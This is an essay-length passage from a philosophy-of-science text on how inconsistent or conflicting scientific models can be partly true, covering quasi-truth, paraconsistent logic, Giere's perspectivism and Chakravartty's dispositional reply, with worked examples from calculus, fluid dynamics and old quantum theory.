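In ordinary logic, a relation either holds or fails between any given things. In what da Costa and French call a partial structure, each relation has three lists, one of cases in which it holds, one of cases in which it fails, and one of cases that scientists have left open. The structure also includes a set of statements that scientists accept as true. A completion of the structure moves every open case into one of the other two lists without contradicting the accepted statements. A statement is quasi-true if it is true in at least one completion.

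A person in a room without windows can feel that it is hot but knows nothing about rain or wind. This partial description of the weather has four completions, because it may be rainy or dry and windy or still. Theory A (hot, rainy, still) is true in one completion and theory B (hot, dry, windy) is true in another, so both are quasi-true although they are incompatible. Theory C, in which it is cold, is not quasi-true. If the person also accepts that it never rains there without wind, A is not quasi-true either.

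No completion makes both A and B true, so "A and B" is never quasi-true, whereas in ordinary logic combining two true statements always gives a true one. *Partial Model Theory* (2024) proves that quasi-truth is the same as ordinary truth when nothing is left open, and that otherwise its logic is not classical.

The label "partial truth" seems generous, because quasi-truth requires very little. "Hot, dry and still" is also quasi-true for the person in the room, even though two of its three claims are wrong. To them, quasi-truth means roughly "for all I know, it could be so". That is a fair description of untested rival hypotheses, but it fits the models of water badly, because physicists already know that water is not continuous.

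Da Costa and French also hoped to account for theories that contradict themselves. Vickers reports that critics had objected to the popular view of a theory as a family of models because nothing can be a model of contradictory assumptions. *Quasi-truth, paraconsistency, and the foundations of science* (Bueno and da Costa, 2007) argues that scientists can rationally entertain inconsistent theories if they treat them as quasi-true and use a paraconsistent logic. But a self-contradictory statement is true in no completion, so it can't be quasi-true. Bueno and da Costa therefore call an inconsistent theory quasi-true when large consistent portions of it are. Some logicians object that classical logic can do this just as well, since anyone may pick out the consistent portions. They suggest a more modest use for the formalism, treating each completion as a set of assumptions that scientists adopt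 for one purpose and drop for another.

### Why a contradiction spreads

To see why scientists would need to keep such sets apart, suppose that someone simply puts A and B together. In four steps, the person can prove anything:

1. It is windy (from B).
2. It is not windy (from A).
3. It is windy or the Moon is cheese (from 1, because "or" needs only one true side).
4. The Moon is cheese (from 2 and 3, because 2 rules out the other side).

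Any statement could replace the one about the Moon. Logicians call a logic explosive if every statement follows from a contradiction in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, most of the standard alternatives to classical logic are explosive too. If physicists reasoned this way from a theory with contradictory assumptions, they could derive every correct prediction and every incorrect one, so the theory's correct predictions would be no evidence for it.

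Stanisław Jaśkowski, a Polish logician, published one of the first remedies in 1948. He imagined a discussion in which a statement is acceptable if at least one participant holds it, and so is anything that follows from it. But nobody may combine statements from different participants. This rule blocks step 4, which combines step 2, from the person who believes A, with step 3, from the person who believes B. Da Costa, Otávio Bueno and French later argued that the logic of quasi-truth is Jaśkowski's logic, with completions in place of participants.

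The remedy is rather drastic, because scientists who use conflicting assumptions do combine them, and often get their best results that way. They need a rule that allows some conclusions and blocks others.

### Chunk and permeate

Bryson Brown and Graham Priest gave a rule for reasoning from assumptions that contradict each other in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004). A reasoner divides the assumptions into consistent chunks and lets only certain kinds of conclusion pass ("permeate") from one chunk to another. Their main example is seventeenth-century calculus, whose users treated a tiny quantity ε as different from zero in one line and equal to zero in the next.

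If a car has travelled x² metres after x seconds, its speed at any moment is the derivative of x², which the old method finds as follows.

1. In the first chunk, ε is not zero. The speed is the distance covered in the next ε seconds divided by ε, which is ((x + ε)² − x²)/ε.
2. Multiplying out the top gives 2xε + ε². Because ε is not zero, one may divide by it, which leaves 2x + ε.
3. Only the equation for the speed, speed = 2x + ε, passes into the second chunk. The assumption that ε is not zero stays behind.
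4. In the second chunk, ε is zero, so the speed is 2x.

After three seconds the car is moving at 6 metres per second, which is correct. If both assumptions were in one chunk, the reasoner could argue that 1 × ε = 2 × ε, because both products are zero, and then divide by ε to get 1 = 2.

Benham, Mortensen and Priest applied the method to the physicist Paul Dirac's delta function, which is zero everywhere except at one point and yet has an area of one beneath it. No ordinary function has both properties. After Dirac, Laurent Schwartz found a consistent theory that serves the same purpose but is considerably more complicated.

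Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom also divides into two chunks. In the first, the electron orbits the nucleus under the ordinary laws of motion, and Bohr's rule about which orbits are allowed gives energies of −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the second, the electron jumps between orbits and gives off light whose frequency is the difference in energy divided by Planck's constant. Only the energies need to pass from the first chunk to the second. A jump from the third orbit to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) ≈ 1.89 electronvolts as red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, which hydrogen does emit. The classical law that an orbiting charge constantly loses energy, which would make the atom collapse, is in neither chunk.

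The method depends heavily on which statements may pass from one chunk to the next. If "ε is not zero" were allowed into the second chunk, the contradiction would return. It is not obvious that Newton or Leibniz followed any such rule, and a modern logician who picks the rule already knows which answers are right. In *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus*, Heyninck and Heeffer find conceptual and technical faults in Brown and Priest's reconstruction. They consider instead an adaptive logic, in which the ordinary rules of inference apply except where a contradiction turns up.

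Even if the reconstruction is accurate, it shows only that people can reason in an orderly way from assumptions that cannot all be true. Two people can do that with conflicting works of fiction. Explaining why the conclusions are true requires looking at what the assumptions are about.

### True parts

Stephen Yablo's *Aboutness* (2014) gives a useful way to separate what is right in a false statement from what is wrong. Yablo defines a part of a statement as something that follows from it without bringing in a new subject. "It is hot and rainy" is a part of theory A. "It is rainy or the Moon is cheese" also follows from A, but it is not a part, because A is not about the Moon. A false statement can be partly true by having a true part. The restriction to parts excludes some of the contrived consequences that ruined Popper's definition, such as "if f then g".

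Truths never contradict each other, so the true parts of incompatible theories are always compatible. The largest true part of A is that it is hot and rainy, and that of B is that it is hot and windy. Together, these parts make up the whole truth, whereas the overlap between A and B contained a falsehood. People with incompatible theories can therefore each know the true part of their own theory, provided that they have good grounds for it, and the conflict comes from the rest. It is hard to tell which part is true without already knowing the truth.

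John Norton, in *The Logical Inconsistency of the Old Quantum Theory of Black Body Radiation*, takes the derivation of a successful prediction as a guide. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for the light inside a hot, closed box, whose colours depend only on the temperature:

u(f, T) = (8πhf³/c³) · 1/(e^(hf/kT) − 1)

Here u is the energy of the light at frequency f and temperature T, per unit of volume and frequency, c is the speed of light, and h and k are Planck's and Boltzmann's constants. The formula fits the measurements extremely well, but physicists derived it from conflicting assumptions. They assumed that the electric oscillators that exchange energy with the light can have only energies that are whole multiples of hf, but they also used results from classical electrodynamics, in which those energies can vary continuously.

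Norton found that the derivation of Planck's formula required rather little from classical electrodynamics. *Inconsistency and scientific realism* (Saatsi, 2014) describes three of the properties Norton kept: radiation has no rest mass, it comes in different frequencies, and mixing radiation of different frequencies or directions neither requires nor releases energy. These are enough to derive the Stefan–Boltzmann law, by which a box that is twice as hot contains sixteen times as much radiant energy. None of them implies that energy varies continuously, so Norton could drop continuity, keep the quantum assumption and still derive the formula. This removed the obvious contradiction, though he only conjectured that what remained was consistent.

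Saatsi generalises this, arguing that scientists sometimes attribute a more specific property to a target than their derivation uses. Early nineteenth-century physicists, for example, thought that light was a wave that vibrates back and forth along its path, as sound does. It actually vibrates across its path, but many of their calculations needed only the correct assumption that it was a wave. Saatsi adds that the unnecessary detail can be useful, because people often find it easier to start from something familiar and concrete.

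Brown and Priest keep all the contradictory assumptions and restrict how people may combine them, whereas Norton and Saatsi discard the assumptions that the derivation doesn't need. For the speed of the car, Norton and Saatsi's approach leads to the modern treatment, in which ε is never zero and the speed is the value that 2x + ε approaches as ε shrinks toward zero. Realists will find this explanation more satisfying, because it identifies something true that could account for the success. When it works, it also answers the argument from knowledge to truth, since the contradictions lie in claims that people had no reason to believe.

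Partial truth doesn't always explain a theory's success, and Saatsi himself helped to find a counterexample. In the nineteenth century Gustav Kirchhoff calculated how light spreads after passing through a hole in a screen. He assumed that the light wave and its rate of change are both zero directly behind the solid part of the screen, and that in the hole they are what they would be if there were no screen. But a wave that meets the first condition must be zero everywhere, so no light should get through at all. Yet the theory's predictions are excellent. In *Miraculous Success*, Saatsi and Vickers conclude that the theory is not even approximately true and that realists must sometimes explain success by something other than truth.

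Old quantum theory is also a hard case for the idea that successful theories are partly true. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld used it to derive a formula for the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines, assuming that electrons travel on elliptical orbits fast enough for relativity to matter. Modern physicists reject the orbits and explain the splitting partly by the electron's spin, which Sommerfeld did not know about, yet they obtain the same formula. Some philosophers see no true part of Sommerfeld's theory that could have produced this success. Others reply that enough of its mathematical structure survives in the modern theory for a realist to explain the success.

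The debate has recently moved to metals. In 1900 Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of small classical particles, and explained why good conductors of electricity are also good conductors of heat. The ratio between the two conductivities, divided by the temperature, is nearly the same in many metals. To calculate it, one multiplies the electrons' capacity to absorb heat by their average squared speed. At room temperature, Drude's assumptions make the first about a hundred times too large and the second about a hundred times too small. The errors nearly cancel. The assumptions give 1.5 (k/e)², where e is the electron's charge, and Sommerfeld's later quantum theory gives about 3.3 (k/e)². (Drude himself got 3, because of a further mistake in his calculation.)

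*Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) takes the case as evidence against explaining a theory's success by its approximate truth. It draws instead on the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who argued in 2000 that a false theory succeeds when its predictions happen to lie close to those of the true one. A realist can answer that Drude was right that the same mobile electrons carry both heat and charge, which helps to explain why different metals have nearly the same ratio. But this true part of the theory does not produce the ratio's value, which Drude got roughly right by luck.

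Philosophers know that Drude's success was luck because they can compare his theory with Sommerfeld's. Norton had the same advantage with Planck's formula, since he identified the true part some sixty years after physicists had replaced old quantum theory. Saatsi acknowledges that realists need to say more about successful inconsistent theories that have no known consistent alternative. Without such an alternative, a derivation can show which assumptions led to a correct prediction, but it cannot rule out that two of them were wrong in ways that cancelled out.

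## Giere's perspectivism and the reply from dispositions, 2005 to 2010

Philosophers who look for the true part of each theory expect scientists to give up the parts that conflict. In 2005 Alexander Rueger suggested that scientists could keep more, because two conflicting models may each describe how the target looks from a certain standpoint, in which case both can be true. A year later Ronald Giere extended the comparison with standpoints to all of science and concluded that scientists can claim truth only relative to a perspective. Chakravartty replied in 2010 that such models give knowledge of dispositions, and that this knowledge holds from every perspective.

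### Two models of one flow

Rueger took his examples from the study of moving fluids. Water has a little internal friction, called viscosity, and the mathematics is much easier if this is ignored. The frictionless equations work well for most of a flow, but they allow water to slide freely past a solid surface. Real water sticks to the surface, so the water touching it does not move. In 1904 the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl divided a flow into a thin "boundary layer" beside the surface, where friction matters, and the rest, where it hardly does. Heidelberger's *Models in Fluid Dynamics* (2004) credits this idea with making idealized mathematical solutions applicable.

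A simple case shows how models of the two regions conflict and how physicists join them. Water flows forward between two horizontal porous plates 10 centimetres apart. Water seeps in through the upper plate and out through the lower one, so all of it also sinks at 1 millimetre per second. Pressure adds 1 millimetre per second to its forward speed every second.

- The frictionless model leaves out viscosity. Water enters at the top with no forward speed and speeds up steadily as it sinks. It reaches the lower plate after 100 seconds, by which time it is moving forward at 10 centimetres per second. At a height of y centimetres above the lower plate, its forward speed is therefore 10 − y.
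- The wall model covers the thin layer just above the lower plate. It includes viscosity but leaves out the pressure, because water crosses the layer too quickly to gain much speed. The forward speed is zero at the plate and levels off at 10, following the formula 10(1 − e^(−10y)).

If we take both models to describe the whole channel, they contradict each other almost everywhere:

| Height above the lower plate | Frictionless model (cm/s) | Wall model (cm/s) | Joined model (cm/s) |
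|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 mm | 9.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 5 mm | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 5 cm | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 cm | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Physicists join the models at the edge of the layer. The speed approaches 10 in the frictionless model as the water nears the plate, and in the wall model as one moves up out of the layer. Adding the two formulas and subtracting the shared 10, which would otherwise be counted twice, gives 10 − y − 10e^(−10y). The difference between this and the solution of the full equations, in which viscosity and pressure act everywhere, is too small to measure.

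As Chakravartty reports Rueger's proposal, each model attributes a relation to the fluid. From one standpoint the fluid looks as if it has one property, and from another it looks as if it has a different one. These claims are compatible, just as a person can stand to the left of Ann and to the right of Ben. Rueger thought it was a mistake to read either model as attributing an intrinsic property, meaning one that the fluid has apart from its relations to other things.

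In the channel, a standpoint can be a choice of scale. The water beside the lower plate seems to move at 10 centimetres per second to someone who measures in centimetres and cannot make out a millimetre. To someone who measures in tenths of a millimetre, the water at the plate is still and the upper plate is too far away to matter. Both are right about how the flow looks at their scale, and the joined formula explains both appearances.

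Rueger (2014), in *Idealized and perspectival representations*, distinguishes such models from the usual kind of idealization. In both cases modellers let some quantity in the equations go to zero, but with different aims. The channel suggests what the difference might be. Ignoring air resistance when calculating the fall of a stone is only meant to make the problem easier, whereas letting the viscosity of the water go to zero also requires choosing a region to look at. Taking the limit at a fixed height gives the frictionless model, and shrinking the unit of height along with the viscosity gives the wall model.

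### Giere's route from colour to truth

In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), Giere tries to find a position between that of some realists, who think that scientists aim at the one true and complete description of the world, and that of social constructivists, who think that scientific knowledge depends mainly on the society that produces it. He wants to hold that scientists study a world they did not make, but can describe it only from some perspective.

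Giere began with colour vision. People with normal colour vision have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in their eyes. A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light to them, although a prism will separate the mixture but not the yellow. Most other mammals have two kinds of cell and most birds have four, so they sort the same lights differently. Giere concluded that colours depend on both the light and the visual system. He did not think this made them arbitrary, since most people see the same objects as similarly coloured in similar circumstances. He called colours real, but said their reality is perspectival.

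Giere thinks scientific instruments resemble eyes in that they respond to only a limited range of inputs and their output depends partly on how they work. His examples include two kinds of brain scan. Computer-assisted tomography (CAT) combines many X-ray photographs into an image of tissue density. Positron emission tomography (PET) detects gamma rays from a radioactive substance, usually injected into the patient's blood, and shows which parts of the brain are active. Neither image is the definitive picture of the brain, and a doctor chooses between them according to what she wants to know.

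Another example is a telescope on the Compton Gamma Ray Observatory, a satellite that orbited the Earth in the 1990s. It responded only to gamma rays with energies of roughly 1 to 30 million electronvolts, and it could not focus them as a lens focuses light. A ray typically struck an electron in an upper detector, lost some of its energy there, changed direction and gave up the rest in a lower detector. From the energies E₁ and E₂ left in the upper and lower detectors, in millions of electronvolts, astronomers calculated the angle φ through which the ray had turned:

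cos φ = 1 − 0.511 × (1/E₂ − 1/(E₁ + E₂))

A ray that left 1 MeV of energy in the upper detector and 2 MeV in the lower had turned through about 24 degrees. Astronomers could infer from this that it came from somewhere on a certain circle in the sky, but not from which point. They made a picture of the Milky Way by finding the arrangement of sources that best accounted for many such circles. Giere therefore thought that astronomers should claim to know what the Milky Way's gamma rays are like as indicated by this telescope, and that they could never drop that qualification.

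Giere then extended the comparison to theories, which he took to be collections of models. General principles, such as Newton's laws, are at the top. Models of particular kinds of system, such as the pendulum, are in the middle, and models of the data, which summarise measurements, are at the bottom. Scientists compare the models in the middle with the models of the data, never directly with the world. So a scientist's perspective affects the result through the theory as well as the instruments.

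Malavolta e Silva, Moreira de Carvalho and Sabadin Ferreira (2025), in *Ecological Perspectivism*, reconstruct the argument that leads from here to a new view of truth:

1. Scientists succeed with several models of one target that attribute contradictory properties to it.
2. Successful models represent their targets accurately.
3. There are no contradictory facts.
4. Therefore accurate representation cannot be truth in the ordinary sense of agreement with the facts.

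Giere replaced truth with similarity. People use a model to represent something for a purpose, and the purpose determines in which respects, and how closely, the model has to resemble the target. Physicists usually calculate the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth as 2π√(L/g), where L is its length. If the pendulum swings out 20 degrees to each side, the true time is about 0.8 per cent longer. The model is similar enough for a playground swing, but a clock with that swing whose maker relied on the formula would lose about eleven minutes a day.

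Giere argued that only a complete model could fit the world exactly, and that nobody has one. He concluded that truth claims "are always relative to a perspective". In his view, scientists can say that, according to a well-confirmed theory, the world seems to be roughly a certain way, but not that the theory gives a complete and literally correct picture of the world itself.

### What the relative claims leave out

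In his last step, Giere assumes that a literally true statement must be complete. "Oslo is in Norway" is a very incomplete description of Oslo, but it is true. Similarity doesn't replace truth either, because "the formula gives this pendulum's period to within 1 per cent" is itself true or false. A clockmaker and a parent at a playground want different degrees of accuracy, but they can agree on how accurate the formula is.

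Votsis (2012), in *Putting Realism in Perspectivism*, makes a similar point about colour. Giere denied that it is an objective truth that the sky is blue, and wrote that the sky merely appears blue to normal human trichromats. Votsis replies that this second statement is as good a candidate for objective truth as any. A colour-blind person can know it, and so could an intelligent animal with four kinds of colour-sensitive cell. Votsis also asks what Giere means by calling colours "real enough". Agreement among people would be too weak a standard, since most people also agree that souls exist. If Giere means more than that, he has to explain how being "real enough" differs from ordinary objectivity.

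The argument from instruments has a similar weakness. Votsis points out that people build gamma-ray detectors because they cannot detect gamma rays themselves, so an instrument has to turn the rays into something they can see. The fact that an instrument contributes to its output does not show that it distorts anything. According to Malavolta e Silva and colleagues, Kane Baker argued in 2020 that Giere confuses what people detect with how they detect it. We see a tree by means of light, but what we see is the tree. The telescope's formula for the angle describes part of the instrument's contribution, and astronomers use it to work back from the output to what is in the sky.

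Giere is right that learning about an object through an instrument depends on having a correct account of the instrument. If astronomers had misunderstood how electrons scatter gamma rays, their picture of the Milky Way would have been wrong, and studying the picture more closely would not have corrected it. But scientists can check one instrument against another that works on different principles. The possibility of such errors is a reason for caution about particular results, but it does not show that every result must always be stated relative to an instrument.

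### Two theses about perspectival facts

Chakravartty begins his reply by separating harmless talk of perspectives from the controversial kind. His friend Peter looked tall across a lunch table and small in the distance. This is no more puzzling than the two maps of Greenland, because Peter has a definite height. Perspectivism becomes controversial when its supporters deny that people can know any such facts.

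He defines a perspectival fact as a proposition that is true only relative to some perspective, or to a limited set of them. A non-perspectival fact is true whatever perspective one takes. This gives two versions of the controversial view:

- P1: People can know only perspectival facts, because non-perspectival facts are beyond their reach.
- P2: People can know only perspectival facts, because there are no non-perspectival facts.

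P2 implies P1, since nobody can know facts that do not exist, but the reverse does not hold, because there may be facts that nobody can know. Giere and Teller both told Chakravartty that they preferred something like P1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Giere's original account did not mention perspectival facts, so a perspectivist might accept neither thesis. Such a perspectivist would still have to explain what "true relative to a perspective" means.

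Chakravartty then considers three arguments for the theses. The argument from detection starts from the two features of instruments that Giere described. The first, that instruments respond to only some inputs, doesn't support P1, because a partial description can be entirely true. Experimenters can use instruments that respond only to charge and motion to learn that charged bodies exert forces on each other, and this finding remains true when other forces are at work.

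The argument that instruments shape their output is better, and Chakravartty grants that it gives P1 some initial plausibility. A scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps a surface with a very fine needle, blurs any detail narrower than about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. But different instruments often support the same conclusion. Light and electron microscopes produce very different images of a cell, and biologists can use both to confirm that it contains certain structures. When the outputs seem impossible to reconcile, Chakravartty gives the same answer as he does for inconsistent models.

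### Salt and light

According to the argument from inconsistency, scientific knowledge must consist of incompatible perspectives, because physicists have only the continuum and particle models of water to go on, and these are incompatible. Chakravartty replies that much scientific knowledge concerns dispositions. To know a thing's mass, charge or acidity is to know how it would behave in various conditions.

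Chakravartty's simplest example is salt. At room temperature, 100 grams of water dissolve about 36 grams of table salt, so if someone stirs in 40 grams, about 4 grams stay at the bottom. The sensible conclusion is that salt dissolves in some circumstances and not in others, which is true from every perspective. Chakravartty calls this a dispositional fact. A pedant might instead conclude that salt is both soluble and insoluble, and that each claim is true from its own perspective. Chemists can also explain the dispositional fact by describing the structure of salt and water and the forces between their molecules, and he calls the facts in such explanations categorical.

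Rueger treats the properties that the models describe as relations, whereas Chakravartty holds that dispositions are often intrinsic, although people learn about them through relations. Salt in a dry jar is soluble even if nobody ever adds water. Relations are involved only when the salt dissolves.

Chakravartty thinks people can know a disposition without knowing its underlying explanation. Nineteenth-century physicists described light as a wave like those in water or air. Physicists now describe it as photons, which are excitations of a field. Light shows wave-like effects in some experiments, such as bright and dark stripes behind two narrow slits, and behaves differently in others. Chakravartty says nobody can explain these differences the way chemists explain solubility, but everyone can know that light behaves in these ways.

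Light is a less clear example than Chakravartty suggests. Modern quantum theory predicts both the stripes and the separate spots that very dim light leaves on a detector. Physicists disagree about what the theory implies about reality, but it does connect the two successful models. Testing whether his answer works without a connecting theory requires a better example.

### Kuhn's worlds again

The last argument for perspectivism, and the only one that Chakravartty thinks could support P2, starts from the meaning of scientific words. If the meaning of a word such as "mass" depends on a whole theory, one might go further and claim that the theory partly creates what the word describes. This view takes Kuhn's "different world" literally, and the philosopher Peter Lipton called it "Kant on wheels". Immanuel Kant held that the human mind shapes the world people experience, always in the same way,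 whereas in Kuhn's version the shaping principles change.

Chakravartty objects that several theories are in use at once, so if each of them shaped reality, water would be both continuous and made of separate particles. He doubts that anyone can make sense of this, though he mentions Mark Colyvan as an exception. Colyvan argued in 2008 that realists should accept inconsistent objects. Chakravartty answers that this argument wrongly assumes realists must believe idealized descriptions to be true.

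The objection is decisive against someone who thinks that all the theories shape a single world. Goodman avoided it by saying that conflicting true descriptions are true of different worlds. Hasok Chang more recently defended a position in between. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang argues that people can think about nature only through some system of concepts, that there are several such systems, and that claims about what exists are true or false only within one of them. This avoids an outright contradiction because nobody asserts the conflicting claims within one system. But it also leaves no way to say that the two models of water are about the same water, which makes it hard to call them partial knowledge of one reality.

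### Explanations that answer different questions

A critic might suspect that dispositions bring perspectives back in, because someone still has to decide which circumstances to consider. Chakravartty replies with the analogy of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks rather than grocery shops, but not why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, which may have more to do with his childhood. The two explanations are compatible, and each is true no matter who asks.

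He argues that questions about what something is work in the same way. "What is water?" is short for a question about which of water's dispositions matter in one set of circumstances rather than another. The circumstances include the experiment, the purpose and the accuracy the scientist needs. A scientist who asks about waves will learn that water behaves like a continuous medium, and one who asks about diffusion will learn that it behaves like a collection of particles.

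The Sutton analogy is weaker than it looks. Sutton's childhood and the money in the banks are compatible facts before anyone asks a question. "Water is continuous" and "water consists of separate particles" are incompatible, and adding a contrast to the question does not change this. They become compatible only when someone rewrites them as claims about how water behaves, so the reconciliation depends entirely on the appeal to dispositions.

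Spehrs (2021), in *Dispositional Realism, Conflicting Models and Contrastive Explanation*, also examines this analogy and concludes that Chakravartty's answer needs a more detailed account of dispositions and a theory of explanatory relevance. In the Sutton example, the words "rather than grocery shops" determine which answer is relevant. In the water case, Chakravartty counts the scientist's goals among the circumstances, but goals alone do not determine which of a thing's many dispositions are relevant to explaining what it does.

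### Irrelevant, unstable or incoherent

He returned to the subject in his 2017 book, *Scientific Ontology*. According to seminar notes from Middlebury College, his main charge there is that every form of perspectivism is irrelevant, unstable or incoherent.

Perspectivism is irrelevant when the perspective has no bearing on what exists. Antoine Lavoisier developed his theory of oxygen from a particular perspective in eighteenth-century Paris, but it doesn't follow that people with other perspectives can't know that things burn in oxygen. Perspectivism is unstable when a claim that seems to depend on perspective turns out not to. If Carol stands between two people in a queue, she is behind one and in front of the other, and all three can agree on both facts. Perspectivism is incoherent when the contradiction between perspectives remains, as it does when Kuhn is read literally.

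Chakravartty offers two kinds of pluralism instead. One, his 2010 account of dispositions, concerns behaviour. The other concerns "packaging", or how people group things. A grove of aspens in Utah, for example, has some 47,000 trunks that share one root system and the same genes. A forester may count 47,000 trees and a geneticist one organism. Like the counts of three and seven in Putnam's tiny world, these do not conflict once it is clear what each person is counting.

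The charge of instability is the most damaging, because it applies whenever a perspectivist states a claim in full. "The sky appears blue to human trichromats" and "the water looks still at the scale of a tenth of a millimetre" are both true for everyone. Perspectivists can avoid the charge by claiming only that all knowledge comes from some perspective and that no perspective covers everything. Malavolta e Silva and colleagues add that the partial views, unlike views of a house, need not combine into one full account. This is a substantial claim about how complicated the world is, and most realists could accept it.

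### How much "behaves like" keeps

Chakravartty's reply works well for salt because salt actually dissolves in one glass and not in another. But water consists of molecules both in a wave and in a still glass, and the continuum model is literally false in both cases. So "water behaves like a continuous medium when it carries waves" cannot mean that water becomes continuous in those conditions, though it could mean several other things.

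It might mean only that measurements of waves agree with what people calculate from the continuum model. This is true from every perspective, but an instrumentalist would accept it too, and defenders of almost any successful model could make the same claim. Seen from the Earth, the planets move, to within a few degrees, like lights travelling on circles whose centres travel on other circles. That is a non-perspectival fact, but it gives nobody any reason to believe that Ptolemy's circles exist.

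A stronger reading includes behaviour that never happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that objects can differ in their dispositions because of behaviour that is merely possible. A glass may be fragile even if it never breaks. Similarly, someone who knows how water is disposed to carry waves knows that if there were a deep sea on Mars, where gravity is weaker, crests 100 metres apart would travel at about 7.7 metres per second, compared with 12.5 on Earth. An instrumentalist can calculate the same speed without believing that water has any lasting property that would produce it.

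Chakravartty wants his argument to work even for people who doubt that dispositions are real properties, so he invites them to substitute conditional statements, such as "if someone put the salt in fresh water, it would dissolve". This makes the argument easier to accept but brings it closer to instrumentalism. Notes from the same Middlebury seminar mention a related worry, that solubility may be only a way of describing salt's molecular structure. If so, that structure makes the talk of solubility true. For water, the particle model describes the corresponding structure, and the continuum model would be only a convenient way of talking about it.

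On its most informative reading, the claim that water "behaves like" a continuous fluid is about what happens inside the water. The average velocity of the molecules in each cubic micrometre changes almost exactly as velocity does in the continuum model, because neighbouring molecules pass momentum to one another. This is a claim about things nobody can see, and it goes well beyond predicting wave speeds. It keeps what the model implies about velocity and pressure but drops the claim that water fills every gap. "Behaves like" can therefore preserve much of the model's content, but only if someone specifies in which respects the likeness holds, as the particle model allows us to do here.

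The particle model also specifies the conditions in which the continuum model works, because it predicts the scale at which that model will fail. Without a better theory, scientists would know only that the continuum model works where they have found it to work. The claim that a target behaves like the model wherever the model succeeds is true of every model and tells us almost nothing about the target. Margaret Morrison, whose example is the atomic nucleus, accuses perspectivists of being instrumentalists under another name where there is no better theory.

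In *Perspectival realism and incompatible models*, Rueger (2016) came to a related conclusion about his own approach. He argues that perspectivists can remain realists only by relying on suitable relations between the models. These are typically limit relations, in which one model results from another as some quantity becomes very small or very large. These relations solve the problem, and the general idea that all knowledge is perspectival adds nothing to them. Realists who are not perspectivists already appeal to the same relations, so perspectivism has no clear advantage.

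The flow between the plates supports this. The two models give 9.9 and 6.3 for the speed of the water 1 millimetre above the lower plate, and we get the speed there from the rule for joining them, not from calling them "perspectives". But Rueger also finds a narrower sort of perspective inside such relations, one that is explicitly part of the models and that realists need. In the channel, this could be the scale on which each model describes the water. The scale is part of the mathematics, and anyone who knows the formulas can move from one scale to the other. Giere thought people could not do this with perspectives in general.

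### Touch and possibilities of action

Some philosophers think the comparison with vision has misled critics. In 2016 Mazviita Chirimuuta distinguished three ideas that Giere had combined: that a perspective is partial, that it reflects someone's interests, and that it results from an interaction between that person and the thing they study. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that Chakravartty and Morrison had attended to partiality and interests but overlooked interaction. She proposed touch as a better comparison. To find out how ripe a peach is, one has to press it, which slightly changes it. On this view, which she calls haptic realism, models are products of such interaction, and it is a mistake to ask whether they mirror the world.

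Touch describes many experiments well, but it fits astronomy less well because nobody can press the target, as Ana-Maria Crețu has objected. The comparison with touch also fails to answer much of the reply from dispositions. "This peach gives way by 3 millimetres under this much pressure" describes a disposition, and it is true for everyone, including people who have never touched the peach. Chirimuuta could answer that scientists do not handle things in order to collect facts of this kind, and that knowledge consists in handling them successfully. The Encyclopedia reasonably calls this a radical change in what "realism" means. Engineers can handle water very successfully with the continuum model, but this does not settle which of the model's claims about water are true.

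Malavolta e Silva and colleagues rebuild perspectivism on the work of the psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson. James Gibson argued that animals perceive "affordances", the actions that their surroundings make possible for them. A tree stump affords sitting to an adult but may not to a small child. Ultraviolet patterns on a flower help a honeybee find nectar but are no use to a person without instruments. Affordances exist whether or not anyone notices them, but they depend on the abilities of whoever might act. Malavolta e Silva and colleagues call their view ecological perspectivism. On this view, scientists gain knowledge of reality by detecting affordances, and what a thing affords them depends on their skills and equipment.

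Giere thought that observation with a microscope is perspectival partly because the microscope shapes the image. Malavolta e Silva and colleagues reject this, following Ian Hacking, who pointed out that people learn to see with a microscope through practice. By moving and treating the specimen, they discover which features belong to it and which come from the lens or the dye. In time they perceive the cell as directly as they perceive a table. Malavolta e Silva and colleagues still consider this knowledge perspectival, because it depends on skills and instruments that other communities may lack. They also think it will always be partial, and they compare a complete theory of everything to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which is as large as the territory and therefore useless.

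Their treatment of conflicting models follows from this. For them, a model is a tool that extends what scientists can do, and it represents a target only when people use language to connect the two. They therefore side with Massimi, who denies that a model must be an accurate map of its target to succeed. If the two models of water are tools for different tasks, they do not contradict each other.

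This is probably the most carefully worked-out defence of perspectivism as a realist position. It comes close to Chakravartty's position, since some philosophers interpret affordances as dispositions, and a child can know that a stump affords sitting to adults. Its proponents are happy to count it as a form of scientific realism if realists accept that knowledge will always be partial. Their distinctive claim, which seems right, is that people's abilities help determine which facts they can discover.

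The answer about tools is less complete. Once scientists use language to connect the continuum model to water, they make claims about water, including that it fills every part of the space it occupies. Saying that water allows people with the right equations to calculate successfully does not explain why it does. The calculations succeed because of how molecules pass on momentum, and people could learn this only by asking what the models imply about water and which of those implications are true.

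## Conflicting models of the atomic nucleus, 2011 to 2026

In 2011 Margaret Morrison argued that physicists have no theory that does for models of the atomic nucleus what the theory of molecules does for the continuum model of water. A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, but physicists also find it useful to think of it as a continuous liquid or as a group of smaller clusters, as Stroberg (2026) explains in *What we talk about when we talk about nuclear structure*. Peierls (1959) had already told readers of *Scientific American*, in *The Atomic Nucleus*, that different approaches suggest different pictures.

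### The liquid drop

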